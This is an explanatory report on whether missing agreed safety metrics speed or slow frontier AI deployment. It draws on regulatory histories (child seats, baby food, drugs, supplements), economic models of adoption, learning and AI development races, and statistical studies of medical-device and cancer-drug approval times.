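# Does the absence of agreed safety metrics slow or speed the deployment of capable AI?

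## What an agreed safety metric is and when its absence could matter

A safety metric is a defined way of measuring how likely a product is to cause harm, or how severe the harm would be. The companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems have no such metric that governments and independent experts also accept as a basis for release, and it is an open question whether this slows or speeds deployment. The lack of an accepted test may keep a new drug off the market, because its maker has to show that it is safe, but may allow a dietary supplement to stay on sale, because the government has to show that it is dangerous.

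To decide whether a product can be released, people need both a safety metric and an acceptance threshold, the value at which the product counts as safe enough. For car brakes, the metric might be the stopping distance from a given speed, and the threshold the longest distance the rules allow. RAND's *When Will We Know Self-Driving Cars Are Safe?* (2016), a commentary by the researcher Nidhi Kalra, describes the pair as a test and a passing grade. An agreed metric is a metric with a threshold that developers, regulators and independent experts all accept as grounds for a release decision. They may dislike the threshold, but they treat a pass as a reason to release the product and a fail as a reason not to.

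Deployment means putting a product into real use by the public, by selected customers or inside the company that made it. The AI products at issue are mainly frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time.

An agreed safety metric gives people on both sides of a release decision evidence for their position. A cautious regulator or nervous executive can cite a pass to justify approving the release, and an objector can cite a fail to argue against it. Without the metric, neither has that evidence, which matters more for whichever side needed it to get its way. In some cases the absence makes no difference, such as when the product does not work yet or when nobody with the power to stop the release would have looked at the result.

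### Three ways for a metric to be missing

In some cases no valid measure exists. In 2002 the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), wanted child car seats to give better protection in side crashes but could not yet propose a rule. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Child Restraint Systems* (2002) explained that the agency had no settled test procedure, no suitable dummy and no criteria for translating the forces on a dummy into likely injuries. The agency also knew too little about how side crashes hurt children, and no other country had a requirement it could copy. Among children up to eight who died in the rear seats of US passenger vehicles between 1991 and 2000, side impacts caused 42 percent of deaths, nearly as many as frontal impacts, which caused 44 percent.

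NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Child Restraint Systems* (2022) introduced the test twenty years later. The test uses the agency's first child dummy designed for side impacts and a sled that simulates a car door crushing inwards. The agency told Good Morning America that it had dealt with frontal crashes first because they are the most frequent, and that the side-impact rule first required years of research. Manufacturers originally had until June 2025 to comply, but NHTSA later proposed moving the date to December 5, 2026.

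Child seats stayed on sale throughout. They were not bad seats, either. In the 2022 rule NHTSA estimated that they were already 42 percent effective at preventing deaths in side crashes among children aged three and under, although no federal side-impact test applied to them. A product that nobody has tested may still be fairly safe. (The estimate came from records of real crashes, a kind of measurement that becomes available only after years of use.)

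For lead in baby food, a measure existed before a threshold did. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had a laboratory method for detecting lead and a programme for sampling food, but its first guidance directly addressing lead in baby food came only in January 2025, according to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *FDA Issues Action Levels for Lead in Baby Food*. FDA's *Action Levels for Lead in Processed Food* (2025) set 10 parts per billion for most such foods and 20 for dry infant cereals and single-ingredient root vegetables. The agency may treat food above those levels as adulterated. It considers the levels achievable for manufacturers who take control measures and expects them to keep reducing lead, so the levels do not mark a point below which lead is harmless.

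More laboratory work alone would not have produced those numbers, because a threshold is partly a decision about how much risk to accept, and people with all the same data can still disagree about that. For example, the safety engineer Koopman argues in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* that a net reduction in harm is only a starting point for judging automated vehicles.

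Finally, the measure and the threshold may both exist while no trusted party can check the result. A used car's tyre tread is easy to measure and the legal minimum is known, but if the only inspection report comes from the seller's own garage, a careful buyer will discount it. Blumenthal, in *Approaches to assessing+communicating about AV safety*, breaks a safety claim into a measure, a threshold and a messenger, who may be a government, an advocacy group or the developer. Aviation has a similar problem. Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani (2018), in *Regulation with Experimentation*, note that since 2005 the US aviation regulator has delegated tests and certification for many aircraft elements to the industry. Outsiders can rely on the results only as far as they trust the regulator to supervise the companies doing the testing.

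These gaps need different remedies. If a measure is missing, research can supply one. If a threshold is missing, someone has to make a decision that enough people will abide by. If the problem is trust, an independent tester needs access to the product. A government that funds more research when the dispute is over the threshold may wait a long time for agreement.

### Who has to prove what

The lack of an agreed safety metric can have opposite effects under different legal rules. Under prior approval, a developer may not sell a product until an authority has accepted evidence of its safety, so the burden of proof falls on the developer. Under free release, the developer may sell without approval, and the burden falls on whoever objects. Recalls, lawsuits or bans follow if the product proves harmful.

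US drug law is the standard example of prior approval. In *Edison Pharmaceutical Company Inc v. Food and Drug Administration* (1975), a federal appeals court said that a drug's sponsor must show that the drug is safe and effective. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the FDA may refuse a drug if tests show that it is unsafe or fail to show that it is safe, if the applicant did not run adequate tests by all reasonably applicable methods, or if there is too little information to tell. The last ground matters most when metrics are missing, because the FDA can still refuse an applicant who has run every existing test if the results don't establish whether the drug is safe.

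Dietary supplements in the same country come close to free release. FDA testimony to the U.S. Senate called their regulation primarily a "postmarket program", in which companies may freely market supplements whose ingredients were on sale before the governing law passed in 1994. Under the U.S. Code, the government must prove every element of its case to act against a supplement as unsafe. The Code also bars the agency from setting manufacturing standards "for which there is no current and generally available analytical methodology".

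A drug's maker must prove that it is safe, while a supplement can be sold unless the regulator proves that it is harmful. When neither can be proved, the drug stays off the market and the supplement stays on it. This is the simplest reason to expect missing metrics to slow deployment under the first rule and speed it under the second. But a regulator under pressure from patients may accept weaker evidence, and a company that is free to sell may still hold back because it fears lawsuits or because its insurers and customers want proof it cannot give.

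Few real systems are pure. Henry and colleagues compare how much different fields rely on approval before sale, withdrawal afterwards and liability, which is the duty to pay for harm:

| Field | Approval before sale | Withdrawal after sale | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary products | Little | Little | Important |
| Aircraft | Certification, on lenient terms | Some surveillance | Important |
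| Medicines | Clinical trials | Some surveillance | Rare |

Even drug approval is provisional. Section 505(e) of the US drug statute, in the Social Security Administration's *P.L. 75–717* (1938), requires the government to withdraw an approval if later experience shows the drug to be unsafe, or if tests by new methods show that its safety is no longer established. A drug approved under an older metric can therefore lose its approval under a new one. Supplement law also mixes the two approaches. The government can act against a new ingredient because there is too little information to give reasonable assurance of its safety, but it has to prove that the information is inadequate.

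A developer can also place the burden on itself by promising to hold a model back until it passes the company's own tests. This is a private form of prior approval in which the company both designs the tests and judges the results.

### What "slower" and "faster" mean

The absence of an agreed safety metric slows a release if the release comes later than it would have with one, and speeds it up if the release comes earlier. Suppose a company finishes a product in January, and the product would pass an agreed test that takes four months. With the metric, the company releases the product in May. Without it, if a regulator must approve the product and spends a year arguing over which test to accept before the four months of testing begin, the release comes twelve months later. If the company needs no approval and releases the product in January, the release comes four months earlier. If the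 product would have failed the agreed test, then needed six months of repairs and a second four-month test, the January release is fourteen months early.

Long approval times therefore don't show that missing metrics cause delay. Henry and colleagues cite an average of twelve years from pre-clinical testing to FDA approval for drugs and three to seven years for medical devices, against less than two years of tests for the Boeing 737 MAX. Much of a drug's twelve years is spent applying an agreed metric, in trials whose design the agency and the companies already accept. The absence of a metric adds only the time lost to not knowing which evidence the agency will accept.

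The answer also depends on which hypothetical metric we use for comparison. A lenient threshold would have allowed the product to be released early, while a strict one might have prevented its release altogether. The sensible comparison is with a metric the parties could realistically have agreed on at the time, though people will disagree about what that was.

For AI, the effect of a delay also depends on which step is delayed. A company can train a model, use it internally, give it to a limited group and release it generally, and a missing metric might delay only one of these steps. If the public gets a model a year late, the company may have spent that year using it for its own research. Some proposals for regulation also distinguish between steps. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for prior approval of frontier AI, maps regulatory checkpoints onto the stages of development. In *Regulating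 Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) have a regulator choose between immediate release and a trial in a sandbox, a restricted setting for gathering evidence. After the trial, the regulator allows public release or withdraws the system. Under this scheme, a product could reach its first users on time and everyone else much later.

### Why cause and effect are hard to separate

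A product with no agreed safety test may arrive late for other reasons, such as working badly or costing too much. Immature technology can also cause both the delay and the missing test, since engineers who do not understand how a system fails can neither build a reliable version nor design a good test for it. Issues in Science and Technology's *Can Automated Vehicles Prove Themselves to Be Safe?* notes that automated vehicles are complex to design and that there is no commonly agreed approach to showing they are safe. The best way to separate these causes is to compare places that have different rules for the same technology, so that its readiness is roughly the same in each.

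Studies of approved products also leave out products that were never released. In the setting that Henry and colleagues model, a developer runs tests before sale and may abandon the project if the results are discouraging. Other projects never begin because the developer sees no route to approval. Since neither kind has a release date, the average delay among approved products will tend to understate how much a missing metric slows things down. But not every abandoned project should count as a loss, because some deserved to fail. Free release also has uncounted cases, namely products that an agreed metric would have stopped and whose harms nobody recorded.

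The third obstacle is that the data used to make metrics comes from deployment. Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2024), in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, analyse activities whose side effects become clearer only once they are under way, when undoing them is costly. Child seats followed this pattern. In 2002 NHTSA complained of a lack of accident data on children. It later found that about 60 percent of the children who died in side crashes while in child seats had been in near-side impacts, where the other vehicle hits the child's side of the car. NHTSA designed its test around that kind of crash, using data that existed partly because seats had been sold for years without a side-impact test.

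Good metrics can encourage wide use, but wide use can also produce the evidence needed for good metrics. Where only use can supply that evidence, waiting for a metric before deployment may be self-defeating. RAND raised this possibility for automated vehicles, whose safety would take decades of test driving to demonstrate statistically. The counterargument is that early deployment puts the first users and the people around them at risk.

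### What different kinds of evidence can contribute

Economic models can show which assumptions make a missing metric slow a release and which make it speed one up, but the size of the effect depends on the numbers the modeller chooses. Statistical studies of drugs and devices can estimate the size better because they cover many products with known dates. However, nearly all of those products needed some form of prior approval, so the studies are less informative about products that can be released without it. Comparisons of automated vehicles and of medical AI under different rules come closer to isolating the effect of the rules, but countries and product types also differ in other ways.

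Histories of products that companies sold first and measured later show how a lack of agreed metrics can speed deployment. They are a skewed sample, since historians mostly write about products that turned out to be harmful. Research on AI tests can establish how much of the lack of agreement in AI comes from poor measures, rather than disputed thresholds or too few trusted checkers, but it cannot by itself show that any release date moved as a result. The most direct evidence of that is the record of what AI companies released and held back, and what governments did meanwhile. This evidence is also the thinnest, because it covers a handful of companies over a few years, and a company's stated reason for delaying a model may not be its main one. Forecasts of release dates have to draw on all this evidence, so its uncertainty about cause carries over to them.

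## Economic models of releasing a product before its harms can be measured

Suppose a product has a 20 percent chance of being harmful. If it is safe, it brings a benefit of 1, and if it is harmful, it does damage of 10. A regulator that counts all the damage expects a net benefit of 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.2 from a release, so it blocks the product. A firm that collects the benefit but bears only a tenth of the damage expects 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 1 = +0.6, so it releases the product if nobody can stop it.

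Now add a test that gives the right answer 90 percent of the time, for safe and harmful products alike. Out of 1,000 such products, 800 are safe and 200 are harmful. The test passes 720 of the safe ones and, by mistake, 20 of the harmful ones. It fails the other 180 harmful products along with 80 safe ones. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the chance of harm after each result:

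P(harmful, given a pass) = (0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9) = 0.02 / 0.74 ≈ 2.7%

P(harmful, given a fail) = (0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.18 / 0.26 ≈ 69%

| | Chance of harm | Regulator expects | Firm expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 20% | −1.2 | +0.6 |
| After a pass | 2.7% | +0.70 | +0.95 |
| After a fail | 69% | −6.6 | −0.38 |

The regulator approves products that pass the test, and the firm does not release products that fail, even when it is free to. The test therefore leads to 740 releases in every 1,000 under either rule. Without it, there would be none under prior approval and 1,000 under free release, so the same metric speeds release under the first rule and slows it under the second. Of the 260 products the test stops under free release, 180 are harmful and 80 are safe.

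This depends on the test being accurate enough to change a decision. With these payoffs, the regulator approves when the chance of harm is below 1 in 11, or about 9 percent, and the firm releases when it is below 50 percent. If the test is right 60 percent of the time, the chance of harm is 14 percent after a pass and 27 percent after a fail, so neither party changes its decision. If the test is right 75 percent of the time, the chances are 7.7 percent and 43 percent, so the regulator approves after a pass, but the firm still releases after a fail. A mediocre test can therefore lead to more releases under prior approval without preventing any under free release.

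The example also shows why the developer and the regulator have to agree on the metric. If the developer believes the test is 90 percent accurate but the regulator believes it is 60 percent accurate, the regulator will still put the chance of harm at 14 percent after a pass and keep the product off the market. For some products, the test can only slow deployment. If the damage were 3 instead of 10, the regulator would expect a net benefit of 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 and approve the product without a test.

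The result also depends heavily on the assumption that the firm bears only a tenth of the damage. The firm might bear so little because the victims are strangers who cannot sue, or because the damage exceeds what it could ever pay. An optimistic firm may release even if it would pay for all the damage. If it puts the chance of harm at 5 percent, it expects 0.95 − 0.5 = +0.45. Guerreiro and colleagues show that making developers pay for the harm they cause leads to the right release decisions if developers and society hold the same beliefs about risk, but not if developers are more optimistic or the law caps what they owe. Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, finds that liability often does better than restrictions imposed in advance. But that model assumes that everyone starts with the same estimate of the risk, an assumption that Guerreiro and colleagues drop.

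### What waiting for a test is worth

Before the test exists, a third choice is to wait for it. Economists call the benefit of keeping a decision open the option value of waiting. Waiting and then approving only after a pass is worth 0.74 × 0.70 = 0.52 to the regulator in the example, compared with 0 for a permanent block. The same plan is worth 0.74 × 0.95 = 0.70 to the firm, compared with 0.60 for releasing at once. The firm therefore gains only 0.10 by waiting, and it will release the product untested if the delay costs it more than that in lost sales. Society would gain far more if the firm waited, since the expected result would improve from −1.2 to +0.52.

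Companies may delay deploying AI because waiting has option value, a reason unrelated to safety. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models companies deciding whether to adopt AI. In the model, faster expected progress can make full deployment today less attractive, because a company that commits now may find it hard to switch to a better system later. A slow rollout is therefore weak evidence that buyers are waiting for safety tests.

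### Waiting while time reveals the risk

The worked example has one product and one decision, but in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) asked how quickly a whole economy should adopt a technology that might turn out to be harmful. In their model, each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one whose productivity grows faster. With some probability a disaster occurs, meaning that the new technology proves to have many harmful uses. If it does, each sector using the new technology suffers damage in proportion to the technology's capability, and some of those sectors cannot switch back.

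Nobody in the model runs a test. Society learns only from the passage of time without a disaster. If μ is the believed probability that a disaster lies ahead, and λ is the rate at which it would arrive if it does, then μ changes according to

dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ)

In the paper's numerical example, μ starts at 20 percent and a disaster, if there is one, takes an average of 20 years to arrive. Under the formula, μ falls to about 8 percent after 20 years without a disaster and about 3 percent after 40.

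A sector should switch to the new technology when the extra output exceeds its expected loss from a disaster. That loss depends on the probability of a disaster, the probability that the sector couldn't switch back, and the damage it would then suffer. Sectors with less to lose should therefore switch earlier, while the others wait until a disaster becomes less likely. Adoption should be gradual because many sectors would be stuck if they all switched at once and a disaster followed. It should typically speed up once society is fairly sure that no disaster is coming.

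It can be best to adopt a technology more slowly when it improves faster. Acemoglu and Lensman assumed that the old technology grows at 2 percent a year and compared new technologies growing at 2.6 and 3.8 percent. They set damages at one to five times a sector's output and assumed that half the sectors could not switch back. Full adoption took about 40 years for the slower-growing technology and almost 60 for the faster one. Applying their formula to these values shows that the first sectors switch to the faster-growing technology after about 9 years instead of 18, but its adoption falls behind that of the slower-growing one after a little over 20 years.

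Faster growth strengthens the case for delay for two reasons. A more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, so faster growth makes being stuck with it more harmful. Faster growth also puts more of the technology's total benefit in the distant future, so a few years' delay gives up a smaller share of it.

The result holds only if damage is large and grows with capability. Faster growth calls for more adoption when damage is smaller than the technology's output, and also when damage stays fixed as the technology improves, a case Acemoglu and Lensman cover in an online appendix. They think growing damage describes AI better because, for example, a model that writes better can also produce more convincing disinformation. That seems reasonable for deliberate misuse but is less obvious for ordinary errors, which may become rarer as a system improves.

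Private firms in the model adopt too early because, like the firm in the worked example, they count only part of the damage. They may also adopt in the wrong order. For example, disinformation could be disastrous for a democracy but profitable for a social media platform, so one of the most dangerous uses might come first. The paper considers a rule that bars the sectors with the greatest potential for harm from adopting the technology until the risk has fallen far enough.

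A safety metric would matter a great deal to the cautious planner in this model. A pass on the 90 percent test would immediately cut the probability of harm from 20 to 2.7 percent. Waiting without a test would take about 44 years to produce the same drop, on the paper's numbers. Firms that ignore most of the damage would not wait that long anyway, so the lack of a test delays them much less.

### Learning about harm through use

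The case for waiting assumes that society learns while it waits. Gans (2025; draft circulated January 2024), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, questioned that assumption and found that releasing AI sooner can be better than waiting. In the model, a planner chooses how widely to release AI in each of two periods. If AI is harmful, the chance of finding out in the first period equals the share of potential users who have it, so the planner learns nothing without a release and would need a full release to learn for certain whether AI is harmful.

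If the product in the worked example had a 15 percent chance of harm and both periods counted equally, a regulator who considered only one period would expect 0.85 − 1.5 = −0.65 and block it. But if the regulator can withdraw the product, full release in the first period reveals whether it is harmful. The second period then adds an expected 0.85, because the product stays on sale only if it is safe. The total is +0.20, so releasing the product to find out whether it is harmful is worthwhile despite the expected loss in the first period. At the original 20 percent, the total is −1.2 + 0.8 = −0.4, and release is still a mistake. It would become worthwhile if the second period lasted twice as long as the first, because a safe product would have more time to produce benefits.

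If release is irreversible, the prospect of learning from use makes a regulator who would have released to everyone more cautious, and one who would have narrowly decided to block the product more willing to release it. At an 8 percent chance of harm, a regulator with no prospect of learning would release to everyone. With learning, it is best to start with about 58 percent of users, so that fewer people are stuck with the product if it proves harmful. At 10 percent, a regulator with no prospect of learning would block the product, but with learning it is best to start with 45 percent of users, for an expected total of about +0.10. If the risk is much higher, the best choice is not to release at all.

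Gans also considers "lab learning", where evidence arrives at a fixed rate however many people use the product. The table shows how each kind of learning affects first-period release, compared with no learning. An optimist here is a planner who, on present evidence, expects the benefits to exceed the harms.

| Source of learning | Release can be reversed | Release cannot be reversed |
|---|---|---|
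| Use by the public | Faster | Slower for an optimist; faster or no change for a pessimist |
| Laboratory | No change | Slower for an optimist, no change for a pessimist |

If a small trial can show whether a product is harmful, full release exposes more people than necessary. Suppose releasing the original product, with its 20 percent risk, to a tenth of users were enough to show whether it is harmful. The trial would cause 0.12 in expected damage and lead to an expected gain of 0.8 in the second period, which is far better than either full release or none. Guerreiro and colleagues include this possibility in their model, where the first few users can supply much of the information. Learning through use therefore supports some early release, but it supports full release only when a small group would not reveal the harm.

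### Rare, delayed and irreversible harms

Gans agrees with Acemoglu and Lensman on most of the economics but disagrees on whether evidence of harm emerges without wide use. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that it does, partly for simplicity and partly because people can recognise many misuses of a technology before it spreads. They acknowledge that early adoption might speed learning, but leave that case for later work. Gans replies that laboratory tests can miss how people change their behaviour once a product is widely used. For example, generative AI might demotivate students by making assessment harder, but over a longer period it might also give them new ways to learn.

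Gans's assumption is better for common harms that appear quickly and stop when the product is withdrawn. If a customer-service system gives wrong answers, its operator can see the complaints within days and switch it off. Delaying release in the hope of finding the problem in a laboratory gives up the product's benefits and may reveal very little.

Rare harms are harder to measure before release. If a product seriously injures one user in 100,000, a trial with 1,000 users has about a 1 percent chance of producing even one case. Raising that chance to 95 percent takes about 300,000 users. This favours learning through wide release if each case is bad but bearable. If a single case could be a catastrophe, wide release would provide the evidence only by causing the event that the regulator wanted to prevent.

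Delayed harm weakens the argument for learning through use in a different way. Suppose a harm takes ten years to appear and a million new people start using the product each year. Ten million people will have used it before the first case, and the absence of cases until then will not be evidence that it is safe. In Gans's model, a product's harm can become apparent within the first period. Guerreiro and colleagues allow short-run harm to differ from long-run harm, but only by random noise that averages zero, so early experience is an unbiased guide to later harm. Neither assumption describes a harm that is always invisible at first.

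The planner in Acemoglu and Lensman's model would also wrongly take years without a disaster as evidence of safety if the disaster could not occur until the technology had been in wide use for a long time. The gradual adoption they recommend still seems safer for severe, irreversible harms, because it limits how much of the economy is exposed. But waiting reduces uncertainty only if somebody uses the time to investigate. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of Gans's argument, says the case for a pause depends on learning about harms during it. For harms that are rare, delayed and irreversible, the value of waiting depends heavily on whether researchers can build a test that works before release.

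Waiting can also be worthwhile even if nothing is learned in the meantime, if it gives people time to prepare. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) models a developer that can release a new AI system either to everyone at once or to defenders first, leaving attackers with the previous generation. In the calibrated game, giving defenders a head start was the better choice, and the best length was 12 or 24 rounds, depending on the set-up.

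### How a race changes the value of waiting

The firm in the worked example gains 0.10 by waiting for the test if no rival threatens its market. But if there is more than a one in seven chance that a rival will take the whole market in the meantime, waiting is worth less than the 0.60 from immediate release, so the firm releases at once. A small threat from a competitor can therefore lead a firm to release its product without waiting for a test, even when the test would be good.

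Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, finds that even a very large danger need not make rivals cautious. In ordinary models of investment, waiting becomes more valuable as the potential loss from a mistake grows. Tan considers two rivals racing for a prize that goes almost entirely to the winner, where a catastrophe would ruin both no matter who caused it. Each rival faces the loss from a catastrophe whether it deploys or waits, so the loss cancels out when it compares the two options, and a larger potential catastrophe does not delay deployment.

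That result depends on the assumption that one rival's restraint does nothing to reduce the danger. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that respond to each other over time and can each slow down or pause while safety research catches up. They race when the hazard is low. At intermediate levels, racing and pausing are both stable, meaning neither firm gains by departing from what the other expects. A higher hazard and faster progress on safety both favour pausing. This suggests that competitors should be more willing to wait for a safety test that is nearly ready than for one that may never arrive.

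*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of such a race. In the model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its project succeeds with probability 0.7 and causes a disaster with probability 0.3. The model also includes "enmity", which measures how much a team minds losing. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

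In the paper's model, more information about capabilities can raise the risk of disaster. For two teams with an enmity of 1 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 2, the risk is zero if neither team knows any capabilities, including its own. It rises to 33 percent if each team knows only its own capability, and to 42 percent if both know both capabilities. With five teams, the risks are 60, 67 and 67 percent, respectively.

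The reason is that knowledge tells a team when taking a risk will pay. A team that knows only its own capability cuts corners if it is weak. When everyone knows everything, the leader looks at the runner-up. It cuts safety just far enough that the runner-up would not gain by cutting its own safety to overtake. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 and accepts a 70 percent chance of disaster. With a lead of 1 or more it takes full precautions. (If enmity is low, public information can be safer than private information, but ignorance is still the safest of all.)

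The information in this model concerns who is ahead, and every team already knows exactly how risky its own choices are, so the model does not imply that safety metrics are dangerous. Its warning applies to capability tests, which could encourage recklessness if the published results showed two developers that they were nearly level. The model also suggests that a perfect safety metric would not be enough to slow a race, because the teams already know the risk and accept it. Changing the result would require a threshold for acceptable risk that binds all of them.

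Even the finding about capability information may not hold in a longer contest. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) notes that the model is static, so teams choose only once and cannot observe a rival's restraint and respond to it. When firms can respond, secrecy may be the greater problem. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Li Gan (2026) reports a result by Fudenberg and Koh that hidden capabilities make it harder for firms to sustain a slow pace together. In Li Gan's own model, developers that publish every capability finding immediately slow to the pace they would have chosen jointly, because none of them can get ahead.

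Li Gan also models a race among three developers, who take 18 months to go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Under a common rule on how much computing power goes to capability research, they take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to about 4 percent. Li Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent as inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and fitted the strength of competition to match that pace. Delay lowers risk in this model because safety research continues in the meantime. If there were no such research and the danger came only from having the systems in use, each extra month would add to the risk.

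Some evidence suggests that people behave roughly as race models assume. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development over at least five rounds, without knowing when the game would end. The main finding was that falling behind pushes people towards unsafe choices. This is consistent with the idea that competition makes people less cautious, although a laboratory game has no customers, lawyers or regulators.

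### What the models cannot measure

None of these models uses real release dates, so they cannot show whether, or by how much, a missing metric delayed an actual drug or AI system. The 40- and 60-year figures in Acemoglu and Lensman's example come from assumed damages, an assumed chance of reversal and a starting probability set at twice the median answer in a survey about existential risk from AI. They describe an ideal path for a hypothetical economy, and Acemoglu and Lensman ask readers to treat their conclusions with caution.

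Much of this work is also about what a planner should do. Real regulators may fear blame for approving a harmful product more than blame for delaying a good one, and so wait longer than the regulator in the worked example. Or they may give way to pressure and wait less. Damage to a firm's reputation may raise its share of the harm well above a tenth, leading it to hold a product back.

For this report's question, the largest omission in these models is disagreement about the test itself. People in the models may be uncertain about the harm, and sometimes disagree about it, but they know how informative the evidence is. They do not argue for years over which test to run or who should run it. The time lost to such arguments depends on institutions as well as payoffs.

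## Drugs and medical devices: statistical studies of clear and unclear approval tests

US approval records show roughly how much time is lost when a company and a regulator do not know which evidence will count. In *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), the economist Ariel Stern found that the first high-risk medical device of its kind spent 34 percent (7.2 months) longer in approval than later ones. Technical novelty seemed to explain little of the gap, and approvals became much quicker after the FDA published guidelines.

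Makers of drugs and high-risk devices must show that their products are both safe and effective, so the tests in these studies measure benefit as well as harm.

### The first device of its kind

Stern's doctoral dissertation, *Essays in the Economics of Health Care and the Regulation of Medical Technology* (2014), gives the fullest account of the study. It covers 847 high-risk devices, such as pacemakers and heart valves, whose makers applied for approval between 1977 and 2007. The FDA sorts devices into narrow product codes by design and purpose, and these devices fell into 249 codes. Stern compared the first device in each code with the next one whose maker applied after the FDA had approved the first. The comparison controlled for the applicant and its experience, the medical speciality, the year and whether the FDA had granted a faster review. Only the first device faced a clear delay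 in approval, and from the second device onwards the order of application made no measurable difference.

Drugs showed the opposite pattern. Among 693 drugs from the same period, the first in its group took 19.3 months on average, against 23.5 months for all drugs. Stern attributes this to drug companies knowing what the FDA expects, which is normally three phases of randomised trials and an application with specified sections. Device trials take many forms because doctors implant and use devices in hundreds of different ways, and the FDA had no general rules that fit them all. In an extreme case, Acorn Cardiovascular believed in 2002 that it was close to approval for a device that shrinks enlarged hearts, but the FDA recommended a much larger trial, which took three more years and cost $30 million.

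Reviewers might also take longer over a first device because they have to learn how it works. To test this, Stern grouped about 180 heart devices into eight families with the same basic function. One family was implantable defibrillators, which correct dangerous heart rhythms. The FDA approved the first one in 1984 and from 1997 created new product codes for later designs, such as a model with two electrodes in the heart. Its reviewers knew the technology by then, but the first device in a new code still tended to take longer. Across the eight families, being first in a code added 7.2 months after Stern accounted for being first in a family. Being first in a family had no detectable effect.

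That second result is uncertain. With only eight families, there were few truly novel devices to study, and the estimate has a margin of error of about 11 months in either direction, so technical novelty could still matter a good deal.

Stern then looked at four sets of FDA guidelines on how the agency would judge particular heart devices. Average approval times fell after each one.

| Device | Guidelines published | Approval before (months) | Approval after (months) | Number of devices |
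|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug-eluting stents | March 2008 | 15.4 | 8.8 | 9 |
| Other stents | April 2010 | 13.5 | 8.0 | 42 |
| Heart valves | January 2010 | 11.8 | 9.0 | 6 |
| Ablation catheters | August 2008 | 14.3 | 9.4 | 7 |

(Stents are small mesh tubes that hold an artery open, and drug-eluting ones also release a drug to stop it narrowing again. Ablation catheters treat irregular heartbeats.)

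After adjusting for differences between the devices, Stern estimated the reduction at 6.1 to 10.1 months, depending on the method. The lowest estimate, a 41 percent reduction, comes from matching these devices with similar ones whose codes never received guidelines.

Only 15 of the 64 devices came after the guidelines, and there are other possible reasons for the fall. The FDA may publish guidelines once it has learned how to judge a device, in which case reviews would have become quicker anyway. By the time it published guidelines for drug-eluting stents, it had already received applications for five and approved four. The agency may also write guidelines first for popular devices, which could get more attention from reviewers. Matching corrects for popularity only to the extent that it is reflected in the data.

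Approval time is also an imperfect measure because it starts when the company applies. A company that learns from the guidelines that it needs a bigger trial will run that trial before applying, so its approval time will fall even if the device reaches patients no sooner. Guidelines could also keep a company from running the wrong trial first, and the figures would not include the time saved. The 41 percent is therefore an estimate of time saved in review, and the effect on release dates could be larger or smaller.

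Stern estimated that a 7.2-month delay costs at least $6.7 million by tying up a device's development money, about 7 percent of the $94 million that a typical high-risk device costs to bring to market. Small private companies seem to avoid going first. By one definition, they made up 10 percent of pioneers among heart devices but 19 percent of followers, although the samples were small and the gap was not statistically significant under every definition. Approval times would not reflect any companies that gave up on a new kind of device altogether.

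### Treatments that companies never try to develop

Budish, Roin and Williams (2013), in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?*, looked for such missing projects in cancer research. A company with a new cancer drug usually has to show that it helps patients live longer, which takes more time when patients would survive for years without it. Of two trials of prostate cancer treatments published in 2011, one enrolled patients whose cancer had spread and took 3 years, while the other enrolled patients with early cancer and took 18. A company paid for the first and the US government's National Cancer Institute paid for the second. A US patent lasts 20 years and companies often file for it before trials begin, so an 18-year trial leaves hardly any time to sell the drug under patent.

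Everyone agrees that survival is a good measure of whether a cancer drug works, but it takes a long time to observe. Trials can instead use a surrogate endpoint, a quicker measurement that stands in for survival. In leukaemia, doctors can count blood cells and examine bone marrow to see whether a drug has brought about remission. Researchers broadly agree that remission goes with longer survival, and the FDA accepts remission as evidence for approving blood cancer drugs. Most other cancers have no surrogate that is as widely accepted.

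Budish and colleagues matched US records of cancer trials from 1973 to 2011 with survival data for 201 combinations of cancer type and stage. Overall, cancers with a five-year survival rate 10 percentage points higher had 8.7 percent fewer trials. Among blood cancers, longer survival was not associated with fewer trials. Blood cancers also had 112 percent more trials than other cancers with the same survival rate.

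Among the deadliest cancers, where a surrogate saves little time, blood cancers and other cancers had similar numbers of trials. Blood cancers had more trials only as survival lengthened, which suggests that the surrogate caused the gap. If blood cancers were simply easier to study, they should also have had more trials when patients die quickly. This is good evidence, though some other advantage confined to slow-moving blood cancers could produce the same pattern. The two groups also differ less sharply than the comparison suggests, since 92 percent of approved drugs for blood cancers relied on surrogates, but so did 53 percent of those for other cancers.

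Survival also improved more for blood cancers. Budish and colleagues estimated that if trials for other cancers had been as short, US patients diagnosed in 2003 would have gained about 890,000 years of life. They valued those years at $89 billion, with a range of $7 billion to $172 billion, so the loss is very uncertain.

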